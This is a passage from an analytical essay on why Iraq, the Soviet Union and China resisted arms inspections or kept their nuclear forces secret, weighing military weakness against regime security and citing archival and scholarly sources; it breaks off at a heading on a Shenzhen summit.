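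Koblentz's *Saddam versus the Inspectors* (2018) argues that Iraq was protecting this security apparatus, and the captured recordings support that view. In them, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. They had reason to be afraid, since the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters. A State Department memo released by the National Security Archive describes the Clinton administration's policy of seeking regime change by giving money and weapons to Iraqi opposition groups.

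The timing also supports Koblentz's argument. Iraq's worst confrontations with inspectors came after 1995, when it had no weapons left and had handed over most of its documents. If Iraq had blocked inspectors only to hide weapons, the obstruction should have faded by then.

Iraq also obstructed inspectors for reasons other than Saddam's safety. In July 1998 Iraqi officials seized a document from an inspector's hands at air force headquarters. It recorded the use of chemical munitions in the war with Iran, and the leadership feared that Iran would use such evidence to claim compensation. Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argues in *Cheater's Dilemma* that the leadership also struggled to control the officials who were supposed to carry out its policy. Some feared that even an authorised disclosure would anger Saddam. According to a Belfer Center summary of this research, officials kept behaving as if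 they had something to hide after Saddam ordered full cooperation in August 1995.

A rival explanation is that Iraq held back because it expected no reward for openness. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter based largely on the captured records, traces this belief to August 1991, when Saddam was recorded complaining that he had given the Americans everything and received "not even a piece of bread" in return. From then on, Iraq mostly admitted only what it thought the inspectors already knew, since any new confession might bring further punishment. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright confirmed Iraq's suspicions in March 1997, when she rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. Saddam told advisers that the choice was between sanctions with inspectors and sanctions without them, and Iraq stopped cooperating in August 1998.

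The two accounts differ on what would have changed Iraq's behaviour. Coe and Vaynman believe that Iraq would have accepted even the most intrusive inspections if they had not endangered the regime. If *Sanctions with Inspectors* is right, safe inspections would not have been enough without a believable promise to lift sanctions. The chapter accepts, however, that the threat to Saddam's rule mattered, especially from 1998. It is hard to settle the question from the records of the late 1990s, because American support for overthrowing Saddam made both the inspections dangerous and sanctions relief unlikely. For the early 1990s, before the inspectors turned to Saddam's own security, the expectation of punishment explains more.

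Washington considered neither explanation seriously enough, although some intelligence analysts had pointed out that Iraq might be protecting the regime. Duelfer (2010), a former deputy head of UNSCOM, recalled in The Foreign Service Journal the assumption that obstruction meant hidden weapons. That assumption also affected how officials read new evidence. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the United Nations that an intercepted order to remove references to "nerve agents" was proof of concealment. According to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts*, a later Pentagon study concluded that this was a misreading and treated the episode as Iraqi cooperation that backfired.

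### Weakness, regime type or regime security?

Weakness explains why Iraq had inspectors, since it had lost a war and could not keep them out without being punished. It also explains why Saddam had to worry about what the United States would do with their findings. It explains less well which sites Iraq contested. In November 1993 the government accepted long-term monitoring of key facilities, after objecting for two years that this breached its sovereignty. In the later 1990s it most resisted the inspections that came close to Saddam.

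The form of government explains this pattern better. Saddam's opponents could remove him only by force, so he depended on bodyguards, secret police and loyal army units, and he had used some of the same people to hide weapons. But authoritarian rule is too broad an explanation. An autocrat would have less to fear from the same visit if he faced no serious plot and no foreign power willing to support one, and an elected government that expects a coup might fear it a good deal. Regime security is therefore best treated as a separate motive. It is probably more common in autocracies, but it should strengthen or weaken with the danger to the leader, even while the form of government stays the same.

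This motive does not always prevail, either. In November 2002, facing an American threat to invade, Iraq readmitted inspectors under a Security Council resolution that gave them immediate access to every site, including the palaces. Refusing inspections had become more dangerous for Saddam than accepting them, even though the United States still wanted him gone and Iraqi intelligence still believed that all foreigners were spying on his security or seeking military information.

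## The Soviet Union in the 1950s

Nikita Khrushchev, who led the Soviet Union from the mid-1950s until 1964, had a real military weakness to hide, because his country could do far less damage to the United States than Americans feared. Saddam Hussein, by contrast, had almost no weapons left to hide when he obstructed inspectors in the late 1990s. In 1956 the Soviet Union had 426 nuclear warheads and the United States had almost eleven times as many, according to *The Cold War Through the Looking Glass*, a memoir essay by Khrushchev's son Sergei in American Heritage. If weakness ever leads states to keep military secrets, it should have done so in the Soviet Union in these years.

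### The bomber gap and the missile gap

At a Moscow air show in 1955, the Soviet air force flew ten Bison heavy bombers, probably all it had, past the reviewing stand repeatedly in different formations. Observers thought they had seen at least 20. Since part of any fleet is usually under repair, American analysts reasoned that the total might be 40. By March 1956 they were forecasting 400 Bisons and 300 Bears, another heavy bomber, by mid-1959, although they admitted they lacked the evidence for a confident estimate. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, which reprints the forecast, puts the number of Bisons ever built at fewer than 100 and the Bear bomber force at about 100.

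The first good evidence on the number of Soviet bombers came from the U-2, a spy plane that flew above 69,000 feet. The US Air Force had claimed that the Soviet Union already had almost 100 Bison bombers. In July 1956 U-2s photographed nine long-range bomber bases, and the photographs showed no Bisons, according to a history of the programme published by the CIA (1992).

Americans then came to fear a missile gap. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. American estimates of the Soviet missile force rose sharply, then fell sharply in 1961, as the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) recounts.

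| Date of forecast | What American intelligence expected | What later evidence showed |
|---|---|---|
| March 1956 | 400 Bisons and 300 Bears in service by mid-1959 | Fewer than 100 Bisons ever built, and about 100 Bears in service |
| December 1957 | Possibly 500 ICBMs between mid-1960 and mid-1961 | Two to four ICBMs in place in 1960 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 ICBM launchers by mid-1961 | 10–25 by the estimate of September 1961, which was still too high |

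Sources differ slightly on how few ICBMs the Soviet Union had deployed in 1960. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* counts two at the end of the year, while Weapons and Warfare counts four by the middle of it. Either way, the United States never had fewer ICBMs in place than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap.

These errors had causes besides Soviet secrecy. American analysts had little experience of building such missiles to draw on when they judged the evidence, and they projected what the Soviet Union could build more than what it was likely to build. The Air Force, whose estimates were usually the highest, stood to gain money if the Soviet threat seemed large, and the Democrats stood to gain votes.

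### Khrushchev's missile bluff

Khrushchev encouraged the mistake. The Soviet missile programme was in such trouble that its main test range launched no ICBMs for almost nine months from May 1958. Yet in February 1959 he told a Communist Party congress that ICBMs were in serial production. That November he told journalists that a single factory had produced 250 rockets with hydrogen warheads in a year. In January 1960 he told the Supreme Soviet, the country's legislature, that the Soviet Union could wipe any attacker "off the face of the earth" (quoted in CIA 1960). When his son Sergei asked why he exaggerated, Khrushchev replied that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power.

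*Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy* (Horelick and Rush, 1965) examines this campaign as a deliberate attempt to deceive the West and compares Soviet leaders' threats with what they could actually have done. The bluff was partly a way to save money. Sergei Khrushchev writes that his father wanted to spend on housing and food, so he stopped the navy's plan for an ocean-going surface fleet and kept the bomber force small. A CIA study likewise concluded that Moscow was using false claims about missiles to make up for having built so few bombers and ICBMs.

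The bluff could work only as long as Americans could not search the whole country. Each U-2 photographed a limited strip of territory, and President Dwight Eisenhower, who worried about provoking Moscow, allowed no flights over the Soviet Union for more than 16 months before July 1959. On 5 February 1960 a British pilot photographed long stretches of railway, because analysts thought that the first Soviet ICBM was too large to deploy away from a railway. The pictures showed no missile sites, but the Air Force still insisted that there might be as many as 100 missiles, according to *The Final Overflights of the Soviet Union, 1959-1960*, a chapter of the U-2 history. The analysts did not treat a lack of firm evidence as proof that there were no missiles. The first successful Corona spy satellite reduced the uncertainty in August 1960, but only a mission in late 1961 proved that there were no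 ICBMs in the unexplored parts of Siberia, according to Day's *Of myths and missiles*.

American secrecy helped the bluff last. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, faced hostile questions in the Senate about his low missile figures and could not reveal that they rested on U-2 photographs. Some members of Congress had earlier suspected the White House of lowering the bomber estimates to save money. Eisenhower kept the flights secret partly because he feared that Americans would lose confidence in a government that broke international law. He also said that if Soviet planes flew over the United States, "the reaction would be drastic".

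The exaggeration probably did not make the Soviet Union safer, because a rival that overestimates a threat may build more weapons to meet it. After the 1956 photographs showed how few Bisons there were, the White House turned down Air Force requests for extra B-52 bombers to "catch up". The discovery of Soviet weakness slowed the American build-up, and no attack followed. But Khrushchev could not have known this in advance, and a leader who feared a surprise attack had reason not to risk revealing weakness.

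### Why Moscow refused Open Skies

At the Geneva summit of 1955, Eisenhower proposed Open Skies, a plan under which each side could legally fly over the other's territory to guard against surprise attack. The Soviet government refused, saying the flights would be a form of spying.

Sergei Khrushchev gives a different reason. He writes that his father feared the Americans would discover how much weaker the Soviet Union was and strike first, though he did not object to the idea itself. Sergei says his father opposed inspections in later years for the same reason. This account is better evidence than the public statement, since no Soviet leader could have admitted such a motive at the time without revealing the weakness. But it is a son's recollection, written decades later for American readers, and the essay portrays Khrushchev as a man who wanted peace.

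Some American officials had reached a similar view in a top-secret paper of 1963, which Coe and Vaynman found in the archives. They judged that Moscow objected to inspectors mainly because the inspectors would find targets for an American strike. Moscow's second reason, they thought, was that Soviet leaders could not tolerate anyone on their territory whom they did not control, which is closer to the regime explanation. The officials were judging Soviet motives from outside, but they had no need to flatter Moscow.

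Soviet leaders accepted on-site inspection in the Antarctic Treaty of 1959. Antarctica had no missile bases or arms factories for inspectors to see and hardly any Soviet citizens for them to meet, so both explanations predict that the Soviet Union would agree. The treaty does count against the idea that communist doctrine ruled out all inspection.

American officials also treated inspection as a source of military intelligence. The 1951 CIA report on disarmament, which recommended limits on inspection, compared what each side would learn. CIA analysts expected the Soviet Union to "gain heavily" from detailed inspection of atomic research, because it had little other intelligence on American work. They expected the United States to learn more about general matters, such as the economy, military training and the upkeep of equipment, because Soviet society was so closed.

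The Soviet Union raised the same problem in public in 1959, when it proposed general disarmament at the United Nations. It warned that until disarmament was complete, a country's rivals might exploit what inspectors saw at its military sites. It therefore proposed disarming in stages, with more inspection at each stage. Western leaders regarded the plan as a propaganda ploy, according to the memoir extracts in Time's *Breaking with Moscow*. That is a reason to doubt that Moscow expected to disarm, but its worry about inspectors was plausible, since the CIA had privately expressed the same worry.

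### Secrecy beyond the missiles

Soviet secrecy covered much more than weapons and predated the nuclear rivalry. The CIA's account describes a country isolated since the revolution of 1917, whose rulers tried to control every part of national life and distrusted anything foreign. The secrecy's early start alone does not prove that the regime caused it, because the young Soviet state was also militarily weak. Sergei Khrushchev recalls that the surprise German attack of 1941 still dominated Soviet leaders' thinking in the 1950s.

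The kinds of information Moscow hid are better evidence of its motives. Soviet mapmakers falsified public maps from the late 1930s, as the head of their agency admitted in 1988. At first the false maps might have confused enemy bomber crews. But by the 1970s American satellites could photograph the whole country, so the maps mainly misled Soviet citizens. In the early 1980s, after poor harvests, the government stopped publishing its grain figures for several years. Publishing them might have weakened its bargaining position with foreign grain sellers, but it would also have embarrassed a government that ran the farms.

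Secrecy about accidents is harder to interpret. In October 1960 a rocket explosion killed dozens of people, including Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the missile forces. The government announced that Nedelin had died in an air crash. Khrushchev later described the explosion in his memoirs, as Time reported. Concealing the explosion spared the leadership embarrassment, but it also hid the missile programme's difficulties from Washington, so the secrecy is consistent with either the form of government or weakness as the explanation.

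Khrushchev could be open about failure when no military secret was at stake. In 1955, the year he refused Open Skies, he sent agricultural experts to Iowa and then welcomed Roswell Garst, an Iowa farmer who sold hybrid corn seed. Around 1962 he asked Garst to inspect the corn on collective farms in southern Russia. Garst found fertiliser by the roadside that the workers had not bothered to spread, and threatened to complain to Khrushchev in person. The request suggests that Khrushchev did not fear every foreign witness to Soviet mismanagement. But Garst was a friendly visitor who reported to Khrushchev, not to a rival government as a foreign inspector would.

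The closed society also made the bluff possible. American planners knew almost nothing about Soviet bases and weapons factories except what Moscow chose to display. In the same forecast that exaggerated the bomber force, they noted that Soviet planners could get nearly complete data on North American targets and air routes from open sources. American missile plans were public enough for politicians to compare them with estimates of the Soviet force. Weakness gave Khrushchev a reason to bluff, but an equally weak government with a free press and an inquisitive parliament would have found it much harder to claim a missile force it didn't have.

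### Parity without inspectors

By about 1970 the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States in long-range missiles, and enough of its missiles would have survived an attack to strike back. Khrushchev's reason for refusing Open Skies therefore no longer applied. In 1972 the two countries signed SALT I, their first agreement to limit long-range missile launchers. Moscow accepted monitoring by satellite but admitted no inspectors.

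The later agreement to limit missile launchers is a weaker test than it looks, because Washington had stopped asking for inspections. It had demanded them in talks on a similar freeze in 1964, although a senior American official later said that the idea was no more acceptable to the Americans than to the Russians. Coe and Vaynman attribute the later agreement to better satellites. The negotiators limited launchers rather than missiles because satellites could count missile silos and submarines but not the missiles themselves.

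In the talks on intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States demanded inspectors with almost unlimited access, because satellites could not keep track of mobile launchers. Moscow refused, believing that inspectors would discover the "strengths, weaknesses, and vital characteristics" of its weapons. A shortage of missiles cannot explain this refusal, because the two sides were about equal in nuclear strength. Fear of losing technical secrets might explain it, and American officials had the same fear. They nicknamed their own side's demand the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because on the same terms Soviet inspectors could have visited a cereal factory.

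### Gorbachev and the missile treaty

Soviet policy changed in 1986, the year after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. At an August meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, one of Gorbachev's security advisers argued that inspections of forces in Europe would let the Soviet Union learn about American troops. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, objected that foreigners would find the Soviet divisions weak and disorganised and "see all that shame". The political leaders outvoted him. Eduard Shevardnadze, then foreign minister, later wrote that opposition to inspection had been "basically an effort to hide our weaknesses and inadequacies".

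According to Coe and Vaynman, the political leaders had concluded that the generals were mostly covering up waste and incompetence. The two scholars take Shevardnadze to mean failings that threatened officials' careers, not ones that the United States could exploit. That reading is open to question, because disorganised divisions are a military weakness as well as an embarrassment, and the politicians had an interest in making the objections they overruled sound petty. Still, the divisions were no stronger after the meeting than before it, so the change was in the leaders' judgement of how much harm exposure would do.

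The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed in December 1987, also needed a technical compromise. It banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked similar and came from the same factory. If American inspectors had opened every canister leaving the plant, they would have learned a great deal about the permitted missile. The missiles' first stages were identical, but their second stages differed in size, so American engineers designed an X-ray device for the factory gate that could measure the second stage through the closed canister. Soviet officials watched its use closely and later complained that its images were several centimetres larger than the rules allowed.

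The treaty also allowed visits to check declared missiles and witness their destruction, as well as short-notice inspections. Both governments accepted that some cheating might still go undetected.

The sensor helps explain why the two sides could agree on monitoring at the missile factory, but not why the Politburo had accepted inspections of its forces in Europe, where an X-ray machine could not keep inspectors from seeing that a division was badly run. By 1987 Soviet negotiators were offering to let inspectors inside missile factories, although the United States was asking only to watch the gates. Some of these offers were probably bluffs, according to Coe and Vaynman, but papers from Gorbachev's advisers show that they were seriously considering factory inspections. In the last weeks of the talks, the Americans were trying to keep some of their own sites off the list of places to be inspected.

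Inspections could also help Gorbachev at home by giving him more control over the armed forces and the arms industry. Secrecy had protected the generals from scrutiny by their own government as well as by the Americans. But the new openness depended on what leaders in Moscow wanted, and Russia has since withdrawn from much of it.

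## China's nuclear secrecy while its arsenal was small, 1964–2019

Khrushchev made a small missile force look large by boasting about it. China, which tested its first nuclear bomb in 1964, had a small force for much longer and published no figures. It had good military reasons for secrecy, but it also concealed information that no attacker could have used.

### A force that might not survive

Until 2006, China's roughly 20 slow-fuelling DF-5As were its only nuclear missiles able to reach the continental United States. They stood in fixed underground silos, and China lacked an efficient early-warning system, so a surprise attack could have destroyed them before they were ready to launch. The Diplomat's *China's Nuclear Modernization and the End of Nuclear Opacity* (2014) argues that secrecy helped make up for these shortcomings. Hiding the number of missiles left a rival unsure how much damage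 any that survived an attack could do.

Wu Riqiang, a former missile designer who teaches international relations at Renmin University in Beijing, explains the same reasoning in a chapter of Li and Zhao's *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* (2016). Washington and Moscow had so many weapons that they could safely give each other the coordinates of their bases, and Britain and France could rely on their submarines. China had few weapons, usually kept its land-based missiles off alert and could not build quiet submarines. It could not be sure of striking back after an attack, so it relied on its rivals being unsure whether it could.

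When a nuclear force is small, hiding how many missiles it has can matter as much as hiding where they are. Suppose American intelligence has found 20 Chinese missiles, and the United States could destroy them all. If China had announced that it had exactly 20, an American president would know that none would be left to strike back. Without an announcement, the president may see a one-in-ten chance that two more are hidden. An attack would then carry a one-in-ten risk of losing two American cities, and few disputes would justify that risk.

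American missile defences also worried China, because if only a few of its missiles survived an attack, even a modest defence might stop them. Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American research and campaign group, told The Strategist that America's pursuit of a missile shield made China doubt it could safely reveal more.

China's nuclear arsenal slowly became less vulnerable. In 2006 China began introducing the DF-31A, a road-mobile missile that crews can prepare much faster because it uses solid fuel. By 2014 about 40 Chinese missiles could reach the continental United States, and in 2016 China added submarine-launched missiles. The arsenal was still small at the end of the decade. Mastro put it in the 200s in a September 2020 comment reprinted in *The Oriana Skylar Mastro Bookshelf* (Erickson 2020).

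### Open about intentions, closed about forces

After its 1964 nuclear test, the Chinese government promised never to use nuclear weapons first "at any time or under any circumstances". Wu calls China the world's most transparent country about when it would use nuclear weapons, because the other nuclear states are vaguer. Chinese officials have often answered questions about the size of the arsenal by pointing to this promise.

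China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first made secrecy more important, because a state that will not strike first has to be able to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate. Two Chinese experts, Zhu Mingzhuan and Bo Yan, argued in a paper for the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chinese Perspectives on Transparency and Security* (2003) that a state harms its interests by lying about its intentions, because this destroys its reputation, but that a weak state needs to keep stronger rivals in doubt about its forces.

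Western governments had reason to want more than China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first, because a government can change its policy much faster than it can build new forces. China did act in keeping with its pledge, for example by holding its weapons at a low level of alert. But without the information China was withholding, foreign governments could not tell whether its forces were suited only to retaliation.

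Some of China's silence may have reflected indecision rather than deliberate secrecy. The physicist Li Bin (2015), in *Chinese Thinking On Nuclear Weapons*, explains that Chinese planners worry about "technical lagging", in which other countries master a military technology that China lacks. They trace this fear to the Western invasion of 1839, in the First Opium War. China therefore develops some weapons just to learn how they work. It mastered the neutron bomb in the 1980s but never deployed it. According to Wu, foreigners who asked what the bomb was for got no clear answer because China had not yet decided whether to deploy it.

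### Mastro's study of Chinese strategic writing

Mastro's *The Vulnerability of Rising Powers* (2016) begins with a puzzle. Western officials and scholars had told China for years that secrecy made its neighbours assume the worst and arm against it. If they were right, China was harming itself. Many experts concluded that Beijing had misjudged its own interests, but Mastro argues that they had misjudged the costs and benefits. Her survey of Chinese sources found four lines of thought:

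- The United States is inherently dangerous because it is a dominant power in decline.
- Transparency makes war more likely while one power is overtaking another.
- Transparency gives an opponent advantages in military operations.
- Only strong states can use transparency to deter others.

The first two beliefs are reasons to buy time, and the third is a reason to hide targets and gaps. The fourth explains why China might not expect to gain what the United States gains by showing its forces. Chinese scholars similarly told Americans in talks that the United States could reveal its exact number of warheads without weakening its deterrent, while China could not.

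Mastro expects China to resist transparency about its capabilities during most of its rise, until it judges that it is approaching military parity with the United States in East Asia. Foreigners would find it hard to tell when China had reached that judgement, because a secretive government is unlikely to publish it. The judgement also concerns the region's whole military balance, so China might keep resisting transparency even after it had a secure nuclear force.

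The study shows that Chinese strategists had a coherent military argument for secrecy, but officials might have used it to defend habits they already had. Examining secrets that the argument does not justify can help test whether they did.

### Secrets with no military value

Wu accepts the military case for secrecy but thinks China could safely reveal some information about its arsenal. In his view, an attacker could use the exact number of weapons, their locations, their precise range and accuracy, or details of their flight paths and guidance. But he thinks China could reveal the rough size of its arsenal, which he put at no more than 300 weapons, without helping anyone plan a disarming strike. Naming missiles under development and announcing their test flights might even strengthen deterrence.

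This distinction makes sense in the example of the 20 missiles. If China stated that it had "no more than 300" warheads, the president still would not know whether American intelligence had found every missile. Foreign experts could also work out a ceiling of a few hundred warheads from how much nuclear material China had produced. Yet China published no ceiling. Wu recommended that it announce one of 300 or 500 and say whether its cruise missiles and bombers carried nuclear weapons.

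China's secrecy also had disadvantages. A research team at Georgetown University estimated that China had 3,000 warheads, and the Russian analyst Victor Yesin put the number at 1,600 to 1,800. Wu considers such figures baseless, but he thinks China's secrecy encouraged them and led some foreign scholars to oppose cuts in their own countries' arsenals.

Other secrets had little to do with war. The Second Artillery Corps, which ran China's land-based nuclear missiles, kept the address of its headquarters off every map. Yet between 2005 and 2011 two American defence secretaries, Donald Rumsfeld and Robert Gates, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff visited the headquarters. The United States was the country most likely to attack and knew where the headquarters was, so the secrecy could hide the address only from the Chinese public.

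Chinese citizens also waited longer than foreigners to see some conventional weapons. China opened the destroyer *Guangzhou* to the Russian public during a visit in 2007 but not to the Chinese public until 2010. Kiselycznyk and Saunders observed that Chinese debates about defence were rare and often relied on Western estimates of China's own forces, because the government published so little.

These examples suggest that weakness was not the only cause of the secrecy, but they do not show that the leadership feared its own people. Wu mostly blames inertia. After 1949 the new state faced serious foreign threats and classified everything related to the military, which he considers reasonable at the time. The rules remained after the danger had passed because China had no regular way to declassify documents and no ministry or military department gained from releasing them.

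Wu also blames the lack of strict disclosure laws and of public pressure. China introduced rules on government disclosure in 2008, and in 2013 Beijing's city government received 16,888 requests for information. But when Wu wrote his chapter, the defence ministry had never published the annual report on disclosure that the rules required. This supports the version of the regime explanation in which nobody can make the armed forces disclose information. Wu's account is also more persuasive than an official statement, because a Chinese scholar had little to gain by criticising his own government's secrecy.

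The government did, however, allow some public discussion of military weaknesses. The Union of Concerned Scientists noted in 2003 that many Chinese magazines and programmes openly discussed the armed forces' significant weaknesses. A television channel run by the army let viewers call in with questions. If the leadership had kept military secrets mainly to look strong at home, it probably would not have allowed this.

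### American visitors to the weapons laboratories

In the 1980s and 1990s China opened almost all of its nuclear weapons research and development facilities, as well as its test sites, to American visitors, who also talked to the weapons designers. According to Wu, the Chinese knew that the visitors included professional intelligence officers and that the United States would learn a great deal.

The visits stopped after the Cox Report of 1999, in which a committee of the US Congress accused China of stealing American warhead designs. China called the charge groundless. The United States later tried and failed to revive the exchanges, even as China's forces were improving.

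Neither China's weakness nor its form of government can explain this change by itself. China was already far weaker than the United States when it let the Americans in, and the Communist Party ruled throughout. But the relationship between the two countries had changed. In the 1980s they were nearly allies, and Wu attributes the access to a relatively high level of trust. A weak state has less to fear from showing its secrets to a partner than to a likely enemy, so the weakness explanation can account for the visits if it considers the state's relationship with its visitors.

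The visits are some evidence against the idea that authoritarian rulers cannot tolerate foreign inspection. But China could stop inviting these visitors, whereas a treaty might have given inspectors a right to return. China could also show visitors a laboratory without revealing where it kept its missiles.

### More openness as China grew stronger

China's government published a white paper on arms control in 1995 and its first defence white paper in 1998, then a new one every two years. Kiselycznyk and Saunders found that transparency increased gradually but modestly between 1998 and 2008. China still released little information about its nuclear forces. Pacific Forum (2019) found that one of the defence white papers had useful material on nuclear doctrine but nothing about specific missiles, modernisation or the future size of the force.

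China became more willing to show its weapons. It first paraded its strategic missiles in 1984 and showed newer ones in 1999, 2009 and 2015. Television commentators identified only the general types at the first two parades but gave the missiles' names at the last two. In October 2013 state media covered the country's first nuclear submarine unit at length.

Other information came out by accident or through leaks. In 2014 people browsing the website of an environmental monitoring centre in Shaanxi province found a reference to the DF-41, a long-range missile that no official Chinese institution had yet acknowledged. The page then became inaccessible. Citizens also photographed military vehicles on the road and posted the pictures online, and the government increasingly tolerated this.

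Greater military confidence was only one possible cause of the new openness. Wu summarises four reasons Li Bin gives for expecting more nuclear transparency. The military reason is that as China's weapons become harder to destroy, their survival will depend on hiding where they are rather than how many there are. The other three are China's growing role in the world economy, the internet and commercial satellite images. These can make a country more transparent even if its forces grow no stronger.

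China's score on the Defense Transparency Index, compiled by IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, fell between 2015–16 and 2018–19. The average score for all the countries in the index also fell, by 8 per cent, so the cause may not have been specific to China.

### What a stronger China was expected to do

In 2010 Chinese writers were debating whether transparency had become useful. Kardon found some arguing that a stronger China could use it to deter others. That January the government publicised a test in which it intercepted a missile in flight as an example of China's transparency. In July an editorial in the state-run *Global Times* said that "transparent drills" added to deterrence.

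Other arguments concerned the Chinese public. Major General Luo Yuan said that people had a right to know how the government spent money on the armed forces, and that learning about military achievements would make them more patriotic. A newspaper article complained that ordinary citizens had less access to their own army than foreign officials did. Officers and commentators could apparently advocate some military openness as a way to strengthen the regime.

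But much of this openness was for show. A Chinese military expert acknowledged at the time that parades did not prove troops could use the weapons in battle. More realistic exercises might have exposed failures. Kardon still expected China to become more transparent as its forces improved, although not necessarily in the ways Western governments wanted. Several other writers made similar predictions but set different conditions.

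| Source | What would have to change | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Kardon | China's military capabilities improve | More military transparency over time |
| The Diplomat | China no longer fears a disarming strike | Perhaps more openness about its nuclear forces and plans, unless culture or diplomacy gets in the way |
| Li Bin, as summarised by Wu | Nuclear weapons survive because rivals cannot find them, even if they know the total | More nuclear transparency |
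| Mastro | China judges that it is close to military parity with the United States in its region | Less resistance to revealing capabilities |

China could have a nuclear force able to survive an attack years before it felt equal to the United States in East Asia. If it published a warhead total during those years, that would roughly match what Kardon, The Diplomat and Li Bin led readers to expect. If it stayed silent, Mastro could argue that it was still too weak in other ways. China's build-up since 2020 makes it possible to test these predictions.

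## China's nuclear build-up since 2020 as a test

Most predictions that a stronger China would become more open date from years when it had only a few dozen missiles able to reach the continental United States. It now has hundreds of launchers for such missiles, and it still publishes no warhead total. The Communist Party has ruled throughout, and Xi Jinping has led it since 2012, so China's strength has changed far more than its form of government. If weakness caused the secrecy, China should have begun to disclose more as it grew stronger.

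### From about 200 warheads to about 600

Every figure for China's arsenal comes from outsiders. The main official source is the Pentagon's annual report to Congress. The best-known unofficial count is in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), which also traces how the Pentagon's figures have changed. Two of the same researchers produce SIPRI's estimate, in *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), so it is not an independent check.

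A third source, *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang 2026), gives a higher starting figure than the Pentagon's. Hui Zhang is a physicist at Harvard who works from Chinese-language material.

| Source of the estimate | Warheads |
|---|---|
| Zhang, for 2019 | About 290 |
| Pentagon, 2020 report | Low 200s |
| Pentagon, 2022 report | More than 400 |
| Pentagon, 2023 report | More than 500 |
| Pentagon, 2024 report | More than 600 |
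| Pentagon, 2025 report | Low 600s |
| Kristensen and Korda, for January 2026 | About 620 |
| Pentagon projection for 2030 | More than 1,000 |
| Pentagon projection for 2035, made in 2022 | About 1,500 |

The arsenal has therefore either doubled or tripled since 2019, depending on which starting figure is right. Growth seems to have slowed recently. To get from 620 warheads at the start of 2026 to 1,000 at the start of 2030, China would have to add about 95 a year, but SIPRI's estimate rose by only about 20 during 2025. The Pentagon also noticed slower production but kept its projection. American forecasts have been badly wrong before. In 1984, the Defense Intelligence Agency thought China might have more than 800 warheads by 1994.

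The new launchers are easier to count because they are visible in satellite images. Since March 2020 China has been building 320 silos for solid-fuel ICBMs in three desert fields, and it is adding 30 in the mountains for older liquid-fuel missiles. That is more silos than Russia uses for its ICBMs. Kristensen and colleagues count 475 Chinese ICBM launchers altogether and think that over 300 of them may have missiles, which could deliver more than 400 warheads.

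Nobody outside China knows how many of the new silos hold missiles. The Pentagon says more than 100 do. Kristensen and colleagues searched images from several satellite companies and saw no widespread loading, though they may have missed it. They can match the Pentagon's warhead total only by assigning as many as 160 warheads to the new silos, so their estimate of 620 warheads depends partly on American intelligence that they cannot check.

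China also has six nuclear-armed missile submarines and is building more, perhaps because a quieter successor is delayed. The Pentagon says the fleet has kept a boat at sea almost continuously since 2021. The submarines' newest missile can reach the north-western United States from China's northern waters, but not from the South China Sea, where the fleet has its main base. On land, China has been practising launching missiles before an incoming attack destroys them, and by early 2025 it probably had five early-warning satellites to support this.

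### What China has shown and what it has withheld

Foreign researchers found the silo fields in commercial satellite pictures in 2021. The Chinese government made no comment at first, while state media dismissed the silos as windmills. Officials later denied that China was greatly expanding its nuclear forces and said it was modernising them for "reliability and safety reasons". This account comes from *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (Zhao, 2024). Tong Zhao, formerly based in Beijing, works in Washington for the Carnegie Endowment, a research organisation.

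China has become more secretive about its plutonium, and has not reported its separated stock to the International Atomic Energy Agency since 2017. Kristensen and colleagues cite an estimate that China has about 2.9 tonnes available for weapons, which with its enriched uranium might be enough for about 1,000 warheads. To go far beyond that, China would have to produce more material. By some estimates, two reactors at Xiapu in Fujian province could supply over 330 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, enough for roughly 110 more warheads at the same amount per warhead. China says the reactors are purely civilian, and some experts consider them a very inefficient way to make bomb material. Regular plutonium reports would help outsiders judge whether the reactors are supplying a weapons programme.

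Chinese and American officials met once to discuss nuclear arms control, in November 2023, but China suspended the talks in 2024, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan. That September China fired an ICBM from Hainan island into the Pacific, its first such test since 1980, and told the United States and several other governments beforehand. The notice made it less likely that anyone would mistake the test for an attack, but it revealed little about China's forces, since foreign radars and satellites could follow the launch anyway.

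China has been much more willing to display its weapons. At a parade in September 2025, it showed a new ICBM launcher, the DF-61, and a nuclear missile for its bombers that it had never displayed before. Another vehicle was labeled "DF-31BJ". The "J" probably stands for the Chinese word for "well", which the army uses for missile silos. If so, the government showed its own citizens equipment for silos it had barely acknowledged building.

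On 27 November 2025 China published a white paper on arms control. It repeated the promise not to use nuclear weapons first and said that China kept its forces "at the minimum level required for national security". China has never said how large that minimum is. The white paper gave no warhead total, planned size or reason for the expansion, as The Strategist's *Want an explanation for China's nuclear build-up?* complained. It criticised American plans for the Golden Dome missile shield, but the silo fields were already years old when Donald Trump first set out that idea in January 2025. Liang (2026), in Arms Control Today, compared the claim of a "minimum level" with American intelligence that a third of the new silos already held missiles.

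In April 2026 China told a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in general terms how it would raise its nuclear forces' alert level in a crisis. It said that the level is "moderate" in normal times and rises only on the orders of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. So China still explains when it would use nuclear weapons but not how many it has.

### The Shenzhen summit

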